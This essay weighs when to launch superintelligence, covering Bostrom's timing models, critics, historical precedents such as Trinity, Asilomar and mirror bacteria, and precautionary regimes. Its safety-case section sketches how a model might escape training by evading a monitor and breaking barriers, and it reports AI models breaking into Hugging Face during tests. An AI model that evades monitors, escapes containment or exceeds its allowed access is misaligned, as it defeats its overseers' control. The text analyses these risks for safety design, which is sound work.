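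Bostrom says that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change his results. That is true of his tables, but the results are alarming. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, then under all these assumptions combined, the best time to launch is when there is still a 21% chance of killing everyone.

### The old, the sick and the poor

The best time to launch differs from person to person. If success added 20 years to everyone's life, a child with 70 years left should refuse any risk above 22%, while an 80-year-old with eight years left could accept up to 71%. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable generally have less to lose and more to gain. A government that prioritizes the worse off should therefore launch sooner than one that weighs everyone's interests equally.

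Bostrom thinks that anyone who says society should protect the young first, because 70-year-olds have already had a full life, is confusing age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

The argument from priority is weaker if the worse off might not get the treatment. Bostrom's models give the long life to everyone who survives the launch, and he sets aside the question of who would gain most. If the farmer in Bolivia had only a 1% chance of getting the treatment, her limit on acceptable risk in the choice between launching now and never would fall from 97% to 25%. If she had no chance, launching would only put her life at risk.

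### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom qualifies his case for speed with a more elaborate model, which separates the time before anyone can build AGI from a deliberate pause between building it and launching it widely. He assumes that safety research will progress faster once researchers can study the real system and use it to help them.

In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI exists, then at 25% a year for one year, and then at 5% or 10% a year for five years. The risk nearly halves in the first 1.3 years, for example from 20% to about 10.5%, and falls more slowly after that.

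Suppose AGI is five years away, and safety research reduces the risk by a tenth each year until then. If an immediate launch would carry a 20% risk, the best pause after AGI arrives is less than four months. If people could also speed up development, they would do better to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. At an initial risk of 80%, they would gain nothing by hurrying, and the best launch date is about eight years away.

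Under the strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", developers should move quickly to AGI, then be ready to slow down before they release it at scale.

He also models safety tests during the pause, which usually identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because systems that keep passing go into use sooner. He concludes that the launch date should depend on the evidence, which helps only if those in charge will act on bad results.

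The strategy assumes that the burst of safety progress will happen and that developers can hold a finished AGI safely while they study it. Nobody has tested either assumption. In one version, Bostrom doubles the death rate during the pause to account for a more dangerous world, but he has the catastrophe itself happen at launch. The AI models that broke into Hugging Face and uploaded malicious software did so during tests.

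A late pause would also require developers to stop just when they had the most to gain by continuing. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, but he says any current lead is a few months, which is shorter than the 1.3-year pause that is often optimal in his model.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would help. Badly written rules could burden developers with paperwork without making anything safer. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military, where outsiders have less oversight. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively when it ends, and people would have had less practice living with weaker systems.

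A pause could also last much longer than anyone intended. The people in charge usually won't be very old or very ill, so they may prefer to wait. When the agreed date arrives, their successors may also prefer to wait.

Bostrom does not estimate how likely these possibilities are, and they can't all result from the same pause. A loosely enforced ban might let reckless developers take the lead, but it would be unlikely to end AI development forever. A tightly enforced worldwide ban might become permanent, though it would leave those developers nowhere to operate. Bostrom acknowledges this trade-off and adds that even a failed campaign might attract more money for safety research.

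His list is a good reason to design a pause carefully, but it does not show that going ahead is safer, because a race to AGI could also bring in the military and leave people little time to adapt.

### Could narrower AI save the same lives?

People would lose much less by waiting if they could get better medicine without AGI. Bostrom accepts that specialised AI or ordinary research might produce treatments for ageing. If people were confident that such treatments would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI, since most people alive today could expect to live that long.

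He tests a version of his model in which death rates fall sharply as soon as AGI becomes possible, but he does not estimate how likely this is. He doubts that near-AGI systems would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach everyone. A superintelligence's treatments would probably face some of the same delays.

If narrower AI could prevent half the deaths that AGI would prevent, the break-even cut in risk would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 percentage points a year. A government that restricted AGI while funding specialised medical AI would therefore give up less than Bostrom's main tables suggest.

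### Häggström's critique and Bostrom's answers

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström says that Bostrom has influenced his thinking on AI about as much as anyone, but he finds Bostrom's argument for speed abhorrent. He objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, replaces what they want with a measure of their well-being, and ignores their consent.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself an easy retreat, because Bostrom can say that he was only exploring one moral view while policymakers take his paper as advice to hurry. This is partly unfair, because the paper's full title limits it to "existing people", and Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But he also calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating that limit, and he ends with a practical slogan that many readers will remember better than the limit.

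Häggström expects that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live for 1,000 years. No poll in this debate has tested this, but the Future of Life Institute found that 64% of American adults opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, which suggests that he may be right about many people.

Bostrom considers people's love for their families, but he thinks the wishes it leads to roughly cancel out. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while her son may want an earlier one for her sake. The wish that humanity should continue doesn't cancel out in this way, because hardly anyone wishes the opposite.

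Readers raised similar objections under an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and Bostrom answered some of them. He agreed that people want the world to go on, but said this belonged in a study of existential risk that he had set aside for possible future work. He claims only that his approach may be one component of a better view, not that it is correct overall. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it means that the delays he calculates don't account for one of the main things people could lose.

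Bostrom also rejected the objection that he lets a planner overrule the patient. In the surgery example, the patient presumably makes the final decision, and an analysis of the odds can inform it. He is right that calculating the odds does not authorize a doctor to operate, and by the same reasoning his paper does not authorize developers to launch.

Another reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom's defenders could reply that earlier generations had no technology with a realistic chance of stopping ageing. But if each generation may risk humanity's whole future for a chance at its own survival, that future depends on no generation ever finding a gamble that looks good enough.

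### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom's models use a person-affecting view, which evaluates a choice by its effects on people who exist regardless of that choice. On this view, a 10% chance that everyone dies is about as bad as the certain death of a random tenth of humanity. On an impersonal view, everyone who might live later also counts, so the 10% chance of extinction is far worse.

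The choice between these views matters more than anything in Bostrom's tables. On the person-affecting view, a year's delay has to cut the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to make up for the 62 million deaths. If 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future and each counts equally, a cut of less than a millionth of a percentage point would be enough.

Bostrom himself made the impersonal argument for patience in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). As he now summarises it, even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. If a good future could last a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of it, while cutting extinction risk by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it on average. That reduction in risk would justify waiting up to ten million years.

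People can reach a different answer from his new paper's without going that far. Someone who thinks the end of humanity would be ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive would find a year's delay justified if it cut the risk of extinction by as little as 0.08 percentage points.

The impersonal view does not always favour waiting. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk*, a forum post, argues that delay tends to reduce the total danger if AI is risky compared with everything else that could destroy humanity, but tends to increase it if engineered pandemics and other technologies are the greater threat.

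*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) turns this into a rule for timing. People should wait as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the yearly risk from other dangers. Suppose those dangers carry a 0.2% yearly risk of extinction, which superintelligence would remove, and the launch risk is 10% and falls by a tenth each year. People should then wait about 16 years, until the launch risk is just under 2%, whereas in Bostrom's basic model they should launch now.

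Binder also shows how better safety research could make things worse. Suppose a selfish developer would launch at any risk below 20%, while humanity would do best to wait until the risk fell to 2%. At a risk of 30%, nobody launches. If researchers then publish a technique that lowers the risk to 10%, the developer launches, and humanity faces a danger it would otherwise have avoided for now. Safety research therefore works best when something also stops developers from launching too soon.

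### Is wealth worth the risk?

AGI could also make people much richer, and the economist Charles Jones has studied how much danger economic growth is worth. *Life and Growth* (2016), as Bostrom summarises it, starts from the idea that extra spending adds less to people's well-being as they get richer, while extra years of life stay valuable. A rich society may therefore do best to slow growth or direct research towards safety.

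Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, making everyone a thousand times richer adds about ten times that amount. But if well-being levels off near what the rich already enjoy, the extra income adds hardly anything for them, and they have little reason to risk their lives for it.

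Growth might also make people safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) argues that humanity is now advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing this. Faster growth could shorten that dangerous period, even if it raised the risk in the near term.

Jones also found that the planner should accept much more total risk if AI lowers death rates. A government therefore has reason to wait much longer if it expects AGI mainly to make people richer than if it expects AGI to help them live longer.

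## How other sciences have handled risks to everyone

At least five times since 1945, physicists and biologists have had to decide whether to go ahead with work that, like AI development, might endanger people who never agreed to it. The physicists judged the danger negligible in both of their cases and went ahead. In the three biology cases, scientists or governments tried to hold some of the work back.

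| Case | Feared harm | Who decided | Restriction and its length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity nuclear test, 1945 | The bomb ignites the atmosphere | Leaders of the secret American bomb project | None | No ignition |
| Large Hadron Collider | Exotic particles or black holes destroy the Earth | The laboratory, advised by physicists | None | In use since 2008 without a disaster |
| Recombinant DNA | Engineered microbes cause new diseases | Molecular biologists, later a government funder | Voluntary halt to some experiments, July 1974 to February 1975, then safety rules | No known outbreak; rules later relaxed |
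| Making pathogens more dangerous | A laboratory causes a pandemic | The US government, as funder | No new federal money for some experiments, 2014 to 2017; a wider cut-off since May 2025 | Work resumed under review after 2017; a funding ban since July 2026 |
| Mirror bacteria | An unstoppable infection of people, animals and plants | Nobody with binding authority | A call not to create them, since December 2024 | None exists, but neither does a global ban |

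### Would the bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked a few colleagues whether an atomic bomb could heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse. Each fusion would release more energy, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the bomb project. According to Nautilus, the two men pressed ahead because they feared a German bomb, and they tried to quantify the risk as work continued.

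Hans Bethe soon found that an atomic bomb was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. The best-known calculation, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, dates from 1946, a year after the first atomic bomb test. Fusion adds energy to hot air, but electrons in the air radiate energy away, and most of it escapes because air is transparent. The reaction can spread only if fusion adds energy faster than radiation removes it. The three physicists deliberately overestimated how readily nitrogen fuses, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. Where the margin was smallest, the losses were about 1.6 times the gains, and only bombs far larger than any then planned could make the air that hot.

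They concluded that no self-sustaining reaction "is likely to be started", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. They also recommended further work, because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, nevertheless considers their refutation fairly definitive.

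Compton's account was less comforting. In an interview published in 1959, he reportedly said that he would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Kent doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced this figure. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. But Compton apparently thought a risk of that size was barely acceptable, and the public could not disagree because the project was secret.

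Häggström compares the release of GPT-4 to this test. The comparison is a little unfair to the physicists, because they could calculate a worst case from well-understood physics, and nobody can yet do that for AGI.

### When a safety argument might be wrong

The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, smashes particles together at close to the speed of light. Before it opened, critics feared that it might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Others worried that a collision might make empty space collapse into a different state. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, relied on safety reviews by physicists, and most of those who wrote the 2008 review worked at CERN.

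Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) concluded in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that collisions in the Large Hadron Collider presented no danger. They argued that cosmic rays have struck the Earth, the Sun and other stars for billions of years, sometimes with more energy than the collider can produce, and these bodies still exist.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, objected that a safety report gives the chance of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

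P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw alone contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, so the overall chance of disaster is about a thousand times the reported one.

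*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the 2008 reviewers, once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. Even if the report had given a figure that low, the estimated overall risk would still be one in a million, assuming the same chance of a flaw and the same danger if there is one.

Scientific arguments do fail this often. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists can also get dangerous calculations wrong. In 1954, American weapons designers predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15 because their model neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

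The safety case for an earlier collider, the RHIC at Brookhaven in the United States, also had a flaw. It relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies despite natural collisions. But people can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would observe Earth's survival even if such disasters were common. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the argument. Their version put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the collider was probably safe all along, but the people who switched it on had not shown this as well as they thought.

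Some of Brookhaven's reviewers also misjudged what their results meant. According to Kent, one group initially wrote that upper limits as high as about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, that limit would allow 600,000 expected deaths. The group removed the phrase after he criticised it, but he understood that the government had authorised the experiments based partly on the original version. The true risk may have been far smaller than the upper limit, but Kent objects that nobody had agreed how small it needed to be. He wants society to set that threshold in advance, with the help of experts who have no stake in the experiment.

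Ord and colleagues respond to the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous. A better objection is that the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is a guess. A mistake in the cosmic-ray argument would not make strangelets exist, and a disaster would still require several other unlikely things to be true. The one-in-a-million figure is therefore an illustration rather than an estimate of the danger from the LHC.

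The best protection against a flawed safety argument is a second argument that does not depend on it. Physicists argued that any black holes the Large Hadron Collider made would evaporate at once. If that were wrong, stable black holes should carry an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced some that stopped inside the Earth, which has survived. If that argument also failed, dense stars would have trapped such black holes, and any that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed stars that we still observe. All three arguments would have to fail for there to be serious reason to worry.

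AGI has no equivalent of cosmic rays, because nothing like it has already happened billions of times in nature. The estimated risks are also much higher. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", so a possible flaw in the argument changes them much less. Possible flaws will matter more when a developer claims that its system is almost perfectly safe, because even a small chance of a flaw could then outweigh the claimed risk, as it did for the researcher who was 95% sure of her reassuring argument. This applies directly to safety cases, the structured arguments that some people want developers to provide.

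A safety argument can also become invalid when the technology improves. In 1999, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* calculated that its safety margin for RHIC would be about 53,000 times smaller for similar experiments at the more powerful LHC, and advised physicists to develop further safety arguments. AI developers face this problem with every major new model.

### Asilomar

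In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg combined DNA from a monkey tumour virus with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts. Bacteria carrying such DNA might escape and make people ill, but nobody knew how likely that was. *Trust in Science* lists particular worries about genes for antibiotic resistance, bacterial toxins and cancer viruses.

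In July 1974, a committee led by Berg publicly asked scientists to suspend a large category of experiments. An article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society calls this self-imposed halt to basic research unprecedented and says "it worked". In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the research could resume with precautions.

The scientists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the risks of combining DNA from different organisms did not wait for proof of safety before letting research proceed. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed that every experiment should include containment in its design, and that the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They set out four levels of physical containment and also recommended biological barriers, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside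 a laboratory. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines for the scientists it funded.

The precautions had drawbacks. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* records that Francis Black of Yale argued at an earlier Asilomar meeting, in 1973, that safety measures would slow the fight against cancer and that scientists should accept some risk, even if a handful of people died. Bostrom makes a similar argument about the harm of waiting for AGI. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) adds that one Harvard biologist moved to a more secure laboratory in New York, while others went abroad. A bill to create a national regulator failed in Congress, and NIH began relaxing its rules after 1977.

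No known epidemic followed, and the technique soon gave diabetics a new source of insulin. The fears may have been exaggerated, or the precautions may have prevented an accident. The biologists lost only about seven months of some kinds of work, and they could loosen the rules as they learned more. They had that chance because a small leak would probably not have destroyed humanity, whereas an AGI catastrophe might.

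### Who was missing from Asilomar

Critics see Asilomar as a case of experts regulating themselves. Only four participants were not scientists, according to one of them in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015). Their job was to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them if a dangerous microbe escaped, and they did not represent the people it might infect.

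The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* reports the charge that scientists set aside social and ethical questions to make the technology seem legitimate and persuade the public to let them control it. An essay carried by the Center for Genetics and Society for the fiftieth anniversary argues that the meeting's real legacy is a model in which scientists govern themselves and expect the public's trust in return, rather than the rules it produced.

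This criticism is largely fair. The scientists deserve credit for warning about the risks of their own work, and outsiders could hardly have known which experiments to stop. But the scientists decided how much risk their neighbours should accept, which was not a scientific question, and they stood to gain from resuming the research. AI companies that write their own safety rules are in the same position, with far more money at stake.

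### Cutting off the money

In 2011, two teams created forms of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters of this work, often called gain-of-function research, said it would help the world prepare for natural pandemics. Critics feared a laboratory accident could cause a pandemic. In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers to pause similar work already under way. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after adopting a system for reviewing proposals one by one.

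On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered a much broader halt to federal funding for gain-of-function research. A stricter review policy was due to start the next day, but the order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reports that the halt was to last until officials had a safer and more enforceable policy. They missed the deadline, and Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

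The White House approved the new policy on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order. The wait was almost four times as long as planned and ended in a ban on federal funding for the most dangerous work. Bostrom worries that a pause could outlast its intended end, and this is at least one real example, although supporters of the ban would say the pause led to the right result.

The policy also has features that AI regulators could copy. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the policy regulates research by its possible consequences, whereas the previous system relied on a list of pathogens. A scientist therefore can't avoid the rules by choosing an unlisted virus. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) adds that researchers, their institutions and the funding agencies must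 each confirm that a project is not in a prohibited category, and that an independent body will review potentially dangerous work.

The policy's main weakness is that its prohibition applies only to federal money, which privately funded and foreign laboratories can do without. According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy also sets up a group to monitor AI's use in biology but does not ban AI from hazardous projects.

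### Stopping before the first mirror bacterium

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but living things use mostly one form of each. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and so might the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria.

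In December 2024, 38 experts warned in *Science* that they could not rule out mirror organisms causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts* reports that they recommended that nobody create such organisms without "compelling evidence" that they would be safe. This is a strong precautionary principle because it places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build a mirror organism.

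Several of the experts had hoped to create mirror organisms until their own analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, two signatories defend scientists' freedom to follow unexpected discoveries but make an exception for this research.

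Some scientists are less sure of the danger. An immunologist whom AAI (2025) interviewed thought the warning included too little about how the immune system might respond and which drugs might work. The biochemist Ting Zhu, who studies mirror molecules, supports caution but doubts that anyone could build a whole mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future. *Mirror Life* (2025) describes a dispute in *Nature* that September over where restrictions should begin, since a ban on earlier steps could also stop useful research. Mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and they may make good drugs because they can last longer in the body than ordinary ones.

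Institutions have moved slowly on mirror life. At a meeting in February 2025 to mark Asilomar's anniversary, scientists signed a statement against creating it, and UNESCO's bioethics committee later recommended a global moratorium. But The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that Britain's main research funder simply added the subject to its guidance on research that people could misuse. Meanwhile, the UN's scientific advisory board found in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus.

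The research organisation RAND published a strategy for preventing mirror life in 2026. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises its argument that governments must act before the first organism exists, because containment might become impossible as soon as an experiment succeeds. There may be few warning signs, so adjusting the rules as research progresses would offer little protection. RAND also wants the United States to work with China from the start. AI has already produced some warnings, such as the Hugging Face break-in, so its regulators can learn more from experience than those dealing with mirror life. But they would face the same problem RAND describes if a superintelligence could not be stopped once built.

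### Does AI meet the conditions for restraint?

These cases suggest four things that make restraint easier.

**Few laboratories.** In 1974, only a small community of biologists could do the experiments, and many of them knew one another. Frontier AI comes close to meeting this condition, since four companies released the 44 large models that had appeared by mid-November 2026. The condition may not last, because knowledge spreads and the cost of matching a given model tends to fall. Having few developers also helps only if they trust one another. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord hoped that new technologies would avoid the wartime race that drove the bomb, because the world was not on the brink of total war. AI has produced a race anyway, both among companies and between the United States and China.

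The leading experts on mirror bacteria broadly agree about the danger, while AI experts disagree widely about the chance of extinction. The biologists of 1974 also disagreed about how dangerous their work was, but they agreed that they did not know and that they should stop certain experiments while they found out. AI developers could do the same without agreeing on a probability. However, they would find it harder to say when they had learned enough, because a few months of research is unlikely to show how a superintelligence would behave.

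The NIH could enforce its rules because biologists depended on its grants, but its guidelines did not bind private companies. The 2026 funding ban has a similar gap. Frontier AI depends mostly on private investors and paying customers, who generally want better models sooner. To have the same influence, a government would have to use the law or control something developers need, such as advanced chips.

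**Safer alternatives.** The biologists at Asilomar could continue most of their research with weakened bacteria and better containment. People who want mirror molecules can make them without creating mirror bacteria. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria, which seem to have few benefits, with nuclear weapons, which gave countries a strategic advantage and already existed when experts warned about them. Like mirror bacteria, AGI does not exist yet by most definitions, but its promised benefits are enormous and governments expect it to bring military power. Specialised AI might provide some of the medical benefits at much lower risk, but it would not satisfy a company that wants to automate most work or a government that is afraid of falling behind.

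## What precaution would ask of AI research

AI research ranges from a mathematician's proof about reward signals to a company's attempt to train the largest model it can afford. A rule that makes sense for the company may be absurd for the mathematician. Governments could sort AI research by danger, as the biologists at Asilomar sorted their experiments.

### Three versions of precaution, five kinds of work

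Under the weak version of precaution, governments and developers should not wait for proof of danger before taking protective measures. Under a burden-shifting version, nobody may take a dangerous step until they have shown it is safe enough. Under a prohibitive version, nobody may take the step while it could realistically lead to catastrophe.

Burden-shifting and prohibition often lead to the same decision today, because no developer can yet show that a superintelligence would be safe, but they could lead to different decisions as the evidence improves. If a developer showed that a training run had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in catastrophe, a burden-shifting regulator with a limit of one in 100,000 would approve it. A prohibitive regulator might still refuse, because there would still be a known way for the run to end in catastrophe.

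Klotz favours shifting the burden of proof to developers and bases this on what he calls the precautionary principle's strongest formulation. But his wording is close to the Rio Declaration's, which is weak and does not require developers to prove anything. Shifting the burden therefore needs a separate justification, and Bengio and colleagues offer a practical one: governments may not be able to build enough expertise quickly, whereas developers already know their systems well.

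The table applies each version to five kinds of work. The harms to avoid are extinction, permanent loss of control and mass death.

| Kind of work | Weak | Burden-shifting | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and safety research | Go ahead and fund more, because it is a cheap way to reduce danger | Go ahead with existing models, because this adds little danger | Go ahead, but build nothing more capable for the purpose |
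| Narrow systems | Go ahead, with controls on who can use hazardous ones | Go ahead with most; developers of hazardous ones must show that the controls work | Go ahead, except with tools that could realistically cause mass death |
| Larger general-purpose training runs | Go ahead with secure computers and constant monitoring | Wait until the developer shows that the run is safe enough, because harm can start during training | Stop, because loss of control is a realistic possibility |
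| AI that automates AI research | Go ahead, with people approving major steps | Wait until the developer shows that the system and the successors it helps build are safe enough | Stop, because people may not be able to check each generation in time |
| Release to the public | Go ahead after testing, with a way to withdraw the model | Wait until the developer shows that misuse and accidents are unlikely enough | Release nothing more capable than the models already in use |

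Theory and safety research are the easiest kinds of research to permit. Bengio and colleagues want governments to protect low-risk academic research from needless bureaucracy. They also ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. When they wrote, only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. But a company could call almost any project safety research, so a regulator should ask whether the work needs a system more capable than any that exists.

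Most versions of precaution would also allow narrow systems because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, it is easier to show that a system is safe when it can do only a few things. A program that predicts how proteins fold can't persuade an engineer to give it a password. Its developer would mainly need to show that nobody could easily use it to design a weapon.

AI that automates AI research needs the strictest treatment of the five, because evidence about one system may not apply to the successors it helps build. If reviewers need two months to check a new model and AI research produces a new generation every month, the model they approve will be two generations out of date by the time they finish. A burden-shifting rule would then have to slow the research to the speed of the review.

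Releasing a model adds the danger of misuse. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it when something goes wrong, but it can't get the model's parameters back once it has published them for anyone to download. Even the weak version of the precautionary principle therefore gives a government reason to treat the two kinds of release differently.

These answers would change if the harm were different. Klotz cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who in 2021 called for a worldwide moratorium until at least 2050 on research that risks creating conscious machines, because they might suffer. Metzinger's rule is prohibitive, and it could stop some safety research that would be harmless to people.

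### What a safety case contains

If developers bear the burden of proof, they need a way to show that a step is safe. The usual proposal is a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

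Suppose a company wants to train a new model. It could build its safety case in four parts:

1. **Claim:** The model will not get out of the company's computers during training.
2. **Argument:** To get out, the model would have to try, avoid the notice of a monitoring system and break through the barriers around it. This is very unlikely.
3. **Evidence:** The company reports how often earlier versions tried to escape in tests, how many staged attempts the monitor caught, and whether expert attackers could break the barriers.
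4. **Independent review:** Outsiders check the evidence and look for routes the company has missed, such as an employee whom the model could persuade to help it.

Anthropic uses the UK AI Safety Institute's definition of a safety case, which requires the case to be compelling, comprehensible and valid. Anthropic thinks a full case could run to hundreds of pages, and that a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world is probably impossible. It says the case would ideally conclude with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

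A case that depends on several layers of protection can look stronger than it is. Suppose the model tries to escape in 1% of training runs, the monitor misses 1% of attempts, and the barriers fail in 1% of the attempts that the monitor misses. If these chances are accurate, the probability of an escape is:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in a million

But a model that can fool the monitor is probably also good at breaking barriers. If it gets through the barriers half the time once it has fooled the monitor, the probability rises 50-fold, to one in 20,000. So reviewers have to check whether one skill could defeat several layers.

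Testing alone can't support very low estimates of risk either. To be 95% confident that something fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. For one in a million, they need about three million. The trials must also resemble the real situation, which is hard to ensure if a model can detect that it is being tested.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) addresses one of the hardest cases, a slightly superhuman system that a company uses internally to automate AI research. Developers would train the system by having AIs point out flaws in each other's answers, and would keep training it while it was in use. The sketch accepts that some of the system's output may still be misaligned, so the argument works best where a few mistakes would do little harm. A false result in one experiment might be tolerable because somebody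 could repeat the experiment, but a single mistake that gave the system control of the company's computers might be impossible to undo.

Safety cases for AI are still experimental. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, recommends them as a way to show decision-makers that an AI system is safe, but lists open questions about how to write them.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an argument that a system is "acceptably safe" to deploy. Even with a perfect safety case, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues want governments to set the limits, employ experts and outside auditors to check the cases, and hold developers liable if their safety claims turn out to be false.

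With eight billion people alive, small differences in the limit matter enormously.

| Chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths | Reduction needed from the superforecasters' 0.38% | Reduction needed from the AI experts' 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | None | 3 times |
| One in 10,000 | 800,000 | 38 times | 300 times |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 3,800 times | 30,000 times |

Regulators in other industries have used much lower limits than 1%. In *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants* (1986), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that reactor accidents should raise a nearby resident's risk of prompt accidental death by no more than 0.1%. Americans' ordinary risk of accidental death was then about five in 10,000 a year, so the limit was about one in two million a year. If AGI exposed everyone on Earth to that risk, it would be expected to kill about 4,000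 people a year.

For airliners, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* sets a target probability of about one in a billion per flight hour for each failure that could cause a catastrophe. Aviation engineers derived this figure from experience with accidents, and AGI has no comparable record. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one in ten million flight hours. The engineers divided that rate among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures.

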